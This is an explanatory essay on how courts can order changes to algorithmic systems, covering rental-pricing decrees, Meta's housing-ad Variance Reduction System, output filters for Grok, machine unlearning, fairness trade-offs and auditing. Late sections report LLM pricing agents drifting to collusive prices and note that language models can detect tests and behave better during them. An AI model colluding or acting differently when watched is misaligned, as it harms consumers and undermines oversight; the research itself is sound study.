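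The Department of Justice wrote a stricter rule for Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. Willow Bridge may not train its own pricing software on outside companies' nonpublic data of any age, or combine rents and occupancy rates from buildings it manages for different owners. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that these limits reduce the risk of competitors using each other's data to plan their prices. Under this rule, a model could learn how tenants respond to rent increases only from one owner's records or from public data, which would put small owners at a disadvantage.

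However, another paragraph lets Willow Bridge use any product that meets the RealPage decree's terms, "notwithstanding" the stricter rule. As written, this exception might cover Willow Bridge's own software. If so, the company could train that software on competitors' data that was at least a year old.

These data limits still allow RealPage to give every client the same parameters, so after retraining, two competing landlords will still receive recommendations based on the same estimates of how tenants behave. Their recommendations should match less closely than before, because the software now applies those estimates mainly to each owner's own data and to public information. Landlords can also reject a recommendation more easily. But the department's original objection to shared parameters applies to the new ones too.

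In an extreme example from the institute, RealPage could recommend a 20% increase to every landlord in a city without using any confidential data. Each landlord, expecting competitors to receive similar advice, could then safely raise rents by 10%. This is unlikely because RealPage would risk another antitrust case. But no restriction on training data would prevent it, and the decree does not limit the resulting rents.

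## Can a court order the result and leave the method to the company?

A court can avoid the question of what a model has learned by setting an outcome target, which is a measurable result that the company must reach by a method it chooses. The best-documented American example concerns housing ads on Facebook. An earlier settlement had restricted the inputs of one Facebook tool, so the company has been subject to both input restrictions and an outcome target.

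### Removing the inputs in 2019

In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents hide their ads from protected groups. The parties settled a year later. One clause dealt with Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes an advertiser's list of people, such as its customers, and finds other users who resemble them. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook agreed that the tool would ignore age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school, ZIP code and the profile field "interested in". It called the new version Special Ad Audiences.

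Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the change made audiences less skewed. They uploaded lists of voters whose gender or race they knew from public records, and had both tools build an audience from each list. For gender, they ran the same ad to both audiences and read Facebook's delivery figures. Facebook does not report race, so they took two large lists of North Carolina voters, one Black and one white, and estimated how much of each list was in each audience.

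| Advertiser's list | What they measured | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | Women's share of ad delivery | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All men | Men's share of ad delivery | over 99% | over 95% |
| All Black | Share of Black voters included | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| All Black | Share of white voters included | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| All white | Share of white voters included | 42.0% | 35.8% |
| All white | Share of Black voters included | 16.9% | 10.4% |

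In a repeat of the race test with 20 new samples for each group, the skew was slightly smaller with the new tool but still there. The evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on gender, because most people in these audiences were on neither voter list.

Sapiezynski and colleagues also posed as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using a list of Facebook's own employees. When they showed a job ad to the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random users. They do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The tool ignored the listed fields, as promised, but users' online behaviour contained proxies for those fields.

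Some of the skew arose after the tool had finished. When the team sent different job ads to one roughly balanced audience, 72% of the people who saw the supermarket ad were women and 66% of those who saw the artificial-intelligence ad were men. Facebook's models choose which members of an audience see each ad, and the 2019 clause did not cover that choice. Facebook's parent company, Meta (2023), acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad even when advertisers cannot target by gender, age or ZIP code.

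### Agreeing on the target after building the system

The federal government had filed its own housing-discrimination complaint in 2018. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta and filed a settlement on the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to develop a Variance Reduction System (VRS). The system was to narrow differences in sex and estimated race or ethnicity between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it.

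When the judge approved the agreement, Meta and the department had not settled how far the gap had to narrow. They were to meet every month to discuss test results, and had until mid-December to agree on numbers. If they did, the agreement would run for four years. Otherwise, it would lapse at the end of the year and both sides would return to their earlier legal positions.

This arrangement avoids ordering a result that no engineer can deliver. But the company knows far more than the regulator about what its system can achieve, and has a reason to ask for easy targets. The two sides reached agreement in January 2023, after a short extension.

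### How the system measures and closes the gap

VRS works in four steps:

1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on its platforms in the past 30 days. It weights each person by the number of ads they saw in that time. Suppose 500 eligible women saw 120 ads each and 500 eligible men saw 80 each. Women account for 60,000 of the 100,000 views, so their eligible share is 60%.
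2. Once the ad is running, Meta measures each group's share of its impressions. An impression is one display of the ad, so a person who sees it five times counts five times. Suppose women receive 75%.
3. Meta calculates the gap between the two sets of shares.
4. If the gap is too large, VRS changes how much the ad bids for particular users.

The formula for the gap is:

gap = ½ × sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

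In the example, that is ½ × (|0.60 − 0.75| + |0.40 − 0.25|) = 0.15, or 15%. To match the eligible audience, 15% of the impressions would have to move from women to men. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced impression appears twice, as one group's surplus and another's shortfall. (The parties call the gap "variance", but it is not the variance that statisticians use. Its technical name is the Earth Mover's Distance.)

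For race, Meta uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and everyone else. If these groups make up 15%, 20%, 55% and 10% of the eligible audience and receive 8%, 16%, 66% and 10% of an ad's impressions, the gap is ½ × (7 + 4 + 11 + 0) = 11%.

The fourth step takes place in an auction. Whenever Meta can show someone an ad, the competing ads each receive a score:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

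The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely a person is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. If the model has learned to predict that men are more likely to click on an ad, the ad will win more auctions for men's attention.

VRS multiplies an ad's bid by an additional number. Suppose an ad bids 10 for a user with an estimated action rate of 0.02 and has a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it loses to a rival at 0.28. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.29 and the ad wins.

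A separate model decides whether to adjust a bid up or down. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model receives the latest measurement of the gap and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the potential viewer. It does not receive the viewer's race or gender, so it can presumably narrow a racial gap only if the embedding carries some information about race. VRS therefore seems to use proxies to counteract other proxies, while the model that predicts clicks can keep everything it has learned.

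### Targets and results

The parties defined coverage as the percentage of housing ads whose gap is no larger than a set limit. A letter to the judge from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) lists targets that rose in three stages during 2023. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the department approved it. The table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and the results from Guidehouse's first and fifth reports, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

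| Limit on the gap | Target for April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions, and Guidehouse verified compliance in the three periods between these two. Even with full compliance, about one in seven of the larger housing ads had a racial gap above 10% in mid-2024.

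Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. The match rules out mistakes in the final arithmetic, but not errors in the totals. To test the earlier stages, Guidehouse invented users and ads and had Meta process them.

Meta adds random noise to its racial totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race. On the invented data, Guidehouse calculated an average gap of 5.0% without the noise, while Meta's calculation with the noise gave 6.7%. The noise also lowered coverage at the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. For one ad, the measured gap ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on identical data. The noise usually made Meta's results look worse, so it probably did not help the company pass, but it makes the figure for any single ad unreliable.

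### Estimating race in order to correct for it

The 2019 settlement barred Facebook's look-alike tool from considering ZIP codes. The 2022 settlement allows Meta to use them to estimate users' race, because Meta keeps no record of it. Meta uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and ZIP code. Meta assigns someone to a group if the probability exceeds 50%. A higher threshold would make the assignments more accurate but leave more people unassigned. Guidehouse found that the measured gap depends on the threshold, though it considered 50% reasonable.

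An order to ignore race, read literally, would forbid all of this. Meta could not find out whether Black users were seeing fewer housing ads, let alone correct the disparity. A company subject to both kinds of order might not be able to obey both.

Careful wording can remove part of the conflict. A court could forbid the use of race in decisions about individuals but expressly allow it in testing. The Meta settlement comes close to this by recording Meta's proposal to use race estimates only for aggregate measurements. But VRS also uses those measurements to adjust bids. When Black users receive too few of an ad's impressions, the system bids more for the kinds of viewer likely to close the gap. Race therefore still affects who sees the ad, even though the bidding model is never given anyone's race. A judge who wanted every user treated without regard to race could object to that, just as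 one might object to adding points to Black applicants' loan scores.

### What an outside test found

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by buying 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as hair care, golf, university courses and insurance. They labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switches VRS on. They did not use real housing ads because leaving the label off one would have broken Meta's rules. Each ad ran for one day with a $20 budget and targeted North Carolina voters, in an audience balanced by race and gender.

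Without VRS, the racial gap was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race. With VRS, it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. Gender gaps were mostly small even without VRS. The team could not see Meta's eligible shares, so it estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with VRS. That estimate favours finding that VRS narrows the gap, because the ads with VRS will naturally lie close to their own average. But the raw figures also changed. An ad for a hair product went 60–65% to Black users without VRS and 43–44% with it.

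VRS brought this improvement, but ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Narrowing a gap without benefiting either group is called levelling down. For housing, it would mean that fewer people of any race learn about an available home.

The settlement allows this because its targets concern only the proportions in which groups receive impressions. Imana and colleagues identify two more results that would satisfy it:

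- An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has divided its impressions equally. If the eligible shares are also equal, the gap is zero.
- Coverage counts ads, whatever their size, so Meta could leave its largest campaigns uncorrected. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads, assuming that housing ads vary in size in a similar way. The largest 19%, the share that may miss the 10% limit for race, accounted for 78.9% of all impressions.

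They do not show that Meta exploited the second loophole. They recommend counting people instead of impressions and setting separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer based on the same research, adds that the targets do not account for combinations of characteristics. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of the eligible audience, and an ad goes only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers. The racial and gender gaps are both zero, but no Black woman has seen the ad. The targets also omit disability, religion, national origin and family status, although the government's complaint covered all four.

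Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads, where the agreement set no targets. When the team labelled the hair-product ad as an employment or credit ad, 55–60% of its impressions still went to Black users, and the gap stayed above 10%. This is limited evidence, from one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the enforceable targets made a difference.

The extra cost may be avoidable. Imana and colleagues also divided a $20 budget equally among four separate campaigns, aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For all the groups they measured, this generally reached more people than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. It is also much easier to explain, but it uses race more openly than VRS does. Housing advertisers could not do it themselves, because the settlement bars targeting options that describe protected groups. Meta would have to infer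 each user's race and divide the budget for them. If a court leaves the method to the company, the company may therefore choose a more expensive method because it looks less like sorting people by race.

### When the order expires

The agreement was due to end on 27 June 2026, and the court kept jurisdiction only until then. Unless the parties obtained an extension, Meta no longer has to run VRS or keep look-alike tools away from housing ads.

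The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering the period to August 2024. The page was last updated in January 2025. On the agreed schedule, ten reporting periods would have ended by April 2026. Later, unpublished reports may exist, since the agreement required Guidehouse to send its findings to Meta and the department but did not require anyone to publish them.

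Meta still had special rules for housing ads in August 2026, judging by a copy of its help page kept by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. The page does not mention VRS, so it does not show whether the system is still running.

The agreement's expiry matters more than it would if the remedy had been to delete a rule. A hospital that removed the race multiplier from its kidney formula has nothing further to do. VRS corrects each ad as it runs, and the agreement never required Meta to change the predictions that the system offsets. If Meta switched VRS off, the old skew would probably return. The government could still sue over new conduct under the Fair Housing Act, because it gave up only the claims it had in 2022, but it would have to prove its case from the beginning.

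### Would the federal government seek such an order today?

An outcome target is a natural remedy for disparate impact, because such claims are about results. If the plaintiff must instead prove intentional discrimination, a court would naturally order the company to stop using the protected characteristic, but the Special Ad Audiences tests show that doing so can achieve little.

In 2019, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule that would have let a company defeat a disparate-impact claim by showing that its model was predictive and did not materially rely on close proxies for protected groups. Sapiezynski and colleagues point out that this is essentially the approach behind Special Ad Audiences.

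The executive order of April 2025 went further, telling agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact enforcement and to review existing consent judgments based on disparate impact. One of its stated objections is that the doctrine pushes businesses to take race into account to avoid liability. VRS does this, so the federal government now looks unlikely to agree to a similar settlement.

The retreat from disparate-impact claims reached lending in 2026 with a change to Regulation B, the federal rule against discrimination in credit. The change matters for cases like the loan-scoring example, in which nobody intended the 30-point deduction. Housing law is harder for an agency to narrow, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. So a state or a private plaintiff could still ask for an outcome target.

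Part of the Meta case might also survive as a claim of intentional discrimination. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the complaint alleged that Meta fed information related to users' sex and race into its delivery system. But that theory would not apply to a model that used only proxies for sex and race.

A change of policy does not cancel a judgment that a court has already entered, but it can weaken the judgment, because someone has to enforce it. Under the Meta agreement, only the department and Meta could bring a dispute to the judge, so a user who never saw a housing ad could not.

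### Ordering a chatbot to stop saying something

A court can also forbid a particular output. xAI's chatbot Grok had falsely written that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction barring xAI from spreading the claim.

A company can try to obey such an order with a filter that checks each draft answer and replaces any that contain the forbidden claim. The model may still produce the claim in its drafts, but users don't see it. Music publishers and Anthropic agreed on guardrails of this general kind for song lyrics in *Concord v. Anthropic*.

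The difficulty is recognising the claim. A filter that matches exact words would miss "the state pays for Campact", or the same statement in Turkish. One that blocks every answer mentioning both Campact and taxes would suppress true statements, including accurate reports of the injunction. A second language model could check the meaning of each draft answer, but it would sometimes be wrong.

Even a filter that rarely fails will let some false claims through if enough people use the chatbot. Suppose 100,000 people ask about Campact's funding, the model drafts the false claim in 5% of its answers, and the filter catches 99.9% of those. About five of the 5,000 false drafts would get through, and each could breach a complete ban. Meta's targets, by contrast, allowed nearly a fifth of its larger ads to exceed the 10% limit for race. A court could set a similar tolerance for a chatbot, though a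 group whose reputation is at stake has less reason to accept one.

Filters work for outputs that are wrong in themselves, such as a false statement or a copied song. They are of little use against discrimination by a scoring model, because any single refusal may be proper, and a filter that examines refusals one at a time would miss a fault that appears only when someone compares many decisions.

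## For which learning algorithms is the remedy impossible?

Lemley and Casey's warning that unlearning may be impossible comes with one qualification, that it depends on how the system learns. It also depends on what "impossible" means. A company that tells a judge it cannot comply might have any of these in mind:

- **The order has no definite technical meaning.** Nobody can say which model would satisfy it.
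- **The goal conflicts with the statistics.** No model could meet it, however engineers built it.
- **The means are lacking.** The company knows what to do but has lost the data, cannot afford the computing, or cannot reach every copy of the model.
- **Later learning undoes the correction.** The company complies, and the system then picks up the association again.

The type of algorithm makes no difference to a conflict with the statistics, but it matters a good deal otherwise.

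### Orders with no definite target

An order to "stop relying on race" can mean several things, but a judge can resolve the ambiguity by choosing one of them. For an order to remove the influence of certain records, the standard is a model retrained without those records. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) found a gap in that standard for models that developers train in stages, such as language models.

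The usual standard depends only on which data remain, so it sets the same target for two models trained on the same datasets in different orders, even though the order affects their weights. Yu and colleagues study "local" unlearning methods, such as gradient ascent and NPO, which calculate their changes only from the records to be forgotten. For linear models trained in two stages, they prove that enough gradient ascent makes two such models diverge, so at most one of them can end up close to the target.

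A model with a single weight shows why gradient ascent amplifies small differences between models. Suppose the model predicts w × x and the true outcome for the record to be forgotten is y. Each step of gradient ascent adds 2ηx(wx − y) to the weight, where η is the step size. Two models whose weights differ by d will therefore differ by (1 + 2ηx²) × d after one step. With 2ηx² = 0.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps.

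The team saw the same divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on four datasets in four different orders, then made it unlearn the dataset that had taught it to refuse unsafe requests. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the safety data came first, but by only 2.9 when it came last. The effect on the models' mathematical ability also varied widely with the order.

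Yu and colleagues do not extend their result to methods that also use the data to be kept, or to methods that prepare for deletion during training, such as sharding. Full retraining still works. A court could also make the target more definite by specifying the same training stages in the same order, without the forbidden records. A company that downloaded its model from someone else may not know the order of those stages.

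### Equal outcomes and unequal base rates

Some goals are impossible for every algorithm. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a limit on models that make yes-or-no predictions and predict "yes" equally often in each group.

Suppose a lender predicts who will default. In group A, a share p₁ of borrowers actually default, and in group B a share p₂. These shares are the groups' base rates. The model predicts default for the same share q of each group. It can be wrong through a false alarm, when it predicts a default that does not happen, or a miss, when it fails to predict one that does. Within group A:

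q − p₁ = false alarms − misses

The error rate is false alarms plus misses, and a sum of two non-negative numbers is at least as large as the difference between them. So group A's error rate is at least |q − p₁|, and by the same reasoning group B's is at least |q − p₂|. Adding these gives:

error in A + error in B ≥ |p₁ − q| + |q − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

The last step holds because going from p₁ to p₂ by way of q cannot be shorter than going directly.

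With base rates of 30% and 10%, the two error rates must therefore add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. If the model predicts default for 20% of each group, it misses at least 10 defaulters in every 100 members of group A and raises at least 10 false alarms in every 100 members of group B. If it predicts default for 10% of each group, it could be perfect for group B, but it misses at least 20 defaulters in every 100 members of group A.

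The errors that the bound requires can barely show in a company's overall figures. If group A makes up only 5% of borrowers and all 20 percentage points of error fall on it, the overall error rate could be as low as 1%. Zhao and Gordon make this point about minorities in general.

An order that tolerates some difference between the groups reduces the bound. If the shares predicted to default may differ by 5 points, the same argument gives a minimum of 15%. Actual errors can exceed the minimum. A lender that predicts no defaults treats the groups identically, but its error rates of 30% and 10% add up to 40%. If a lender's present model has error rates that add up to 35%, the theorem alone does not show that equal approval rates would make its predictions worse.

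This limit applies to equal outcomes, not to the weaker demand that a model ignore a factor. A lender could ignore race and still predict default for 30% of one group and 10% of the other, if incomes and debts revealed who would default. A company therefore cannot cite the theorem to show that an order to disregard race is impossible to follow. The theorem also does not rule out equal error rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect predictor would achieve them even when base rates differ.

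A related conflict arises with risk scores. A lender's scores are calibrated within each group if about 30% of the group's members with a score of 30% default, and likewise for every other score. Each group's average score must then equal its base rate, the share of its members who default. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) concludes that calibrated scores cannot have equal averages across groups with different base rates. Neither a ten-line scorecard nor a neural network could comply with an order that required both calibration and equal averages for such groups.

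### Lost data, cost and copies

More often, the company could describe the corrected model but has no practical way to produce it. To retrain without a competitor's 2,000 loan records, the lender needs its own 8,000, which it may have deleted under a privacy policy. Even the shortcut for linear regression, subtracting records from running totals, requires both the totals and the records to subtract. A judge who ordered the lender to destroy the copied records immediately could therefore eliminate the easiest way to remove their influence. The order should require the lender to correct the model before destroying the records.

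Researchers usually justify avoiding full retraining by the time and computing it takes. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu et al., 2024) calls it impractical for large-scale models for this reason. This objection is about resources, so a company that already retrains every few months, as RealPage did, can hardly raise it.

Copies of a model are harder to correct. A developer can correct the model on its own servers, but it may have no control over versions that customers have installed or strangers have downloaded. It also cannot easily correct other models trained on its model's outputs. If those outputs are loan decisions, the new model can learn the old pattern from them directly, which is what the Massachusetts attorney general suspected at Earnest. With language models, a pattern can also pass through outputs that seem unrelated to it.

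### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

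*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) restates the original finding's condition that both models must share a base model, meaning that they started from the same trained weights. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that training one such model on the other's outputs moves its weights in a similar direction, whatever the outputs are about.

Later experiments suggest that transfer can occur without a shared base, but that it is much rarer and weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small language models and counted how often a student came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training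 data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between models from different families, OLMo and Qwen.

The training method matters too. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. Transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size, usually faded when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing, and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a small model, so it cannot be purely a product of LoRA. However, the effect does not seem to grow as traits pass through successive models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), seven traits passed down this way mostly weakened or held steady.

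The practical risk for a court is that a replacement model could inherit the discarded model's behaviour. A company might fine-tune the same base model on text that the discarded model wrote, after filtering out every mention of race. These experiments give a reason to treat all such text as forbidden data, but they mostly involved harmless preferences such as favourite animals, so they do not show that a racial penalty would be passed on in the same way.

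### A correction that wears off

Some systems keep adjusting their weights while in use. Suppose the lender's model updates itself every night using the latest repayments, and an engineer obeys an order by setting the weight on race, which was −30, to zero. If race is still an input and new loans show the old pattern, each update moves the weight back towards −30. Say that it closes 1% of the remaining distance each time. After t updates, the weight is:

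weight = −30 × (1 − 0.99^t)

Half the penalty has returned after 69 updates, or about ten weeks, because 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5. After 230 updates the weight is about −27. The penalty returns even though the lender complied fully on the first day and nobody has since decided to disobey.

Deleting race as an input would stop this weight from returning, but the weight on the postcode's default rate would then drift from −4 towards −7 at the same pace, reaching about −5.5 after 69 updates. To make the correction last, the engineer has to build it into the updates, for instance by penalising any racial gap in scores at every step. The order therefore has to cover future updates as well as the existing model.

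### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

A system can also relearn behaviour that never came from a forbidden record or input. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which two sellers each used a simple learning program to set prices. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and could not communicate.

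Each program kept a table of 3,375 values, one for every combination of the two latest prices and its own next price. After each round, it updated the value of the price it had just charged:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value available next round)

Here α sets the speed of learning and δ sets how much future profits count. The programs tried random prices often at first and less often over time. With typical settings, they took about 850,000 rounds to settle. By then they were earning 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing sellers. If one cut its price, the other responded with cuts, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

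An inspector could read all 3,375 values without finding one that represents collusion. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the extra profit fell from 85% of the monopoly level to about 20%. But it rose most of the way back in less than a tenth of the original learning time, even though the programs no longer tried prices at random.

Changing the inputs did work in this market. Programs that could not remember past prices could not punish a price cut, and ended up charging nearly competitive prices. That remedy may not work for other algorithms, however. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. In 25 of the 28 possible pairings, prices ended up near the competitive level. But two copies of an algorithm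 called UCB, which learns only from its own profits, kept prices close to the maximum. A court might therefore be more effective if it ordered a different algorithm instead of restricting the present one's inputs.

Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents based on GPT-4 did so within 300 rounds when told to maximise long-run profit, though their instructions did not mention cooperation. A seemingly harmless change in the wording of the instructions shifted prices substantially. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

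These agents adapt without any change to their weights. Each one receives the market's recent history and the notes it wrote in the previous round. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, it charged more. Freezing the model's weights would therefore not stop such an agent from returning to high prices, because what it learns from the market is in the notes and the history.

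Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested possible remedies on agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1, using an index on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. With the wording that produced the highest prices, the agents averaged 0.569. Warning them that someone was monitoring the market lowered this to 0.242. Replacing the warning with an undisclosed penalty, subtracted from their profits when prices stayed high, lowered it to 0.080. These figures each come from only seven runs with one model, but they suggest that changing what the agents earn works better than warning them.

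Such agents do not always keep prices high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that collusion weakened when one agent cared about future profits and the other did not. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could keep prices high when they saw full details of recent rounds, including their rival's prices, and set a new price each round. Agents facing copies of themselves moved towards competitive prices when they worked from summaries and updated their pricing plans only occasionally. An auditor who checked only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

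### How the families of algorithm compare

Two common kinds of model fall between the lender's short formula and a neural network. One, the nearest-neighbour method, stores past cases and bases each prediction on the most similar ones. It might find the 50 past borrowers who most resemble an applicant and use the share who defaulted as its prediction. Deleting the 2,000 copied records ends their influence at once, because later searches no longer include them. The influence of race is harder to remove. The lender can leave race out when measuring similarity, but in a segregated city the 50 most similar borrowers may still be mostly of the applicant's race.

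A tree ensemble combines hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts applicants through a series of questions, such as whether their debts exceed $20,000. An engineer can search the trees for questions about race, but proxies for race may be scattered across all of them. Deleting a record means rebuilding every tree the record affected. In a random forest, each tree usually trains on a random sample that includes about 63% of the records, so each record affects about 63% of the trees. In a boosted ensemble, each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so deleting one record can change every later tree.

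The table leaves out conflicts with the statistics, which are the same for every family.

| Family | Is the target definite? | Are the means available? | Does the correction last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecards and linear models | Yes for inputs and records; proxies need a definition | Nearly always, if the company kept its data | Until the next refit |
| Nearest-neighbour methods | Yes for records; for race, it depends on how the method measures similarity | Yes, because the method stores its data | Until new records bring back the pattern |
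| Tree ensembles | Yes for records; proxies need a definition | Usually, by rebuilding the trees | Until the next rebuild |
| Deep networks | Yes for records if the company retrains; for race, only as a test of behaviour | Often doubtful, because of cost, missing data and copies | Further training or compression can undo an edit |
| Systems that keep learning in use | Only if the order covers future updates | Depends on the underlying model | Not unless every update enforces it |

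### Could the company just replace the system?

A company that pleads impossibility can nearly always freeze the system, retrain it or use something else. A lender, for example, can go back to a readable scorecard or to loan officers. Lemley and Casey mention that a court could order a company to take badly trained systems out of service and train new ones from scratch, although they warn that controlling the training data does not guarantee the behaviour. If an order only forbids something, the company can obey it by switching the system off.

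This reply is mostly right. Freezing the weights stops the nightly drift in the loan example, and clearing the notes and history as well would stop a language-model agent from building on past rounds. But the 20-point minimum follows from arithmetic, so a lender that must predict default equally often in both groups still faces it after replacing its neural network with loan officers. Replacing the lender's own system also doesn't recall the copies that other people hold.

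Apart from those cases, and orders too vague for anyone to carry out, "impossible" usually means too expensive or too harmful. Whether that excuses a company from obeying is a legal question, but engineers can say what each option would involve. A frozen loan model grows less accurate as the economy changes. A scorecard may misjudge more applicants than the network it replaces, but a lender could probably put one into use within weeks. If a hospital switches off a model that detects collapsed lungs, some of the harm falls on patients, possibly including those the judge wanted to protect.

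## How could a court tell whether the model has stopped?

A company that has edited, retrained or replaced its model will tell the judge that the problem is gone. The judge needs a way to check that claim, and the right check depends on what the order required.

An expert can read the code to confirm that engineers have deleted an explicit rule, removed an input, or set the training program to skip certain records. But a neural network's code is mostly instructions to multiply and add numbers. It looks the same whether or not the fitted weights penalise Black applicants, so the expert has to run the model to find out.

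### Changing the factor and nothing else

The simplest experiment is to score an application, change only the applicant's race, and score it again. With the lender's original formula, the score drops by 30 points. The formula always gives the same score for the same inputs, so one pair of applications proves that it uses race.

This test misses proxies. After the lender deleted race and retrained, the formula had no race item to change, so the test would find no effect, even though the penalty had shifted to the postcode. A tester could change the postcode too, but a postcode can be linked to risk for reasons unrelated to race, such as the employer's closure in Northside. A lower score would not show which link the model had learned.

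Often the input has no single item that a tester can change. Nobody knows how to alter a chest X-ray so that only the patient's race differs. With a chatbot that rates CVs, a tester can swap the names, but names also hint at age and social class. A pass also applies only to the kinds of CV tested. Language models can sometimes detect a test, so good behaviour during one is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

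### Comparing approval rates

Comparing how often a model approves each group can pick up proxies, because it measures results whatever route produced them. But it requires data on applicants' race, and small gaps take a lot of applicants to detect. If the true approval rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed is:

applicants in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For approval rates of 50% and 48%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2496) ÷ 0.0004, or about 9,800 applicants in each group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number:

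| Approval rates | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 48% | 9,800 |
| 50% and 49% | 39,200 |

If only one applicant in ten is Black, detecting the two-point gap takes about 5,400 Black and 49,000 white applicants. A lender with 2,000 applications a month would need more than two years to collect that many, and would probably have retrained the model by then. The lender can save time by running the new model on old applications, as long as today's applicants are similar to the earlier ones.

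A company could also pass by testing too few people. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the test would miss a real two-point gap about 85% of the time. A judge should therefore not accept "no significant difference" as proof of compliance. The order could instead require the company to show, with 95% confidence, that the gap is smaller than two points. Even if there were no gap, the company would need about 13,100 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of showing this.

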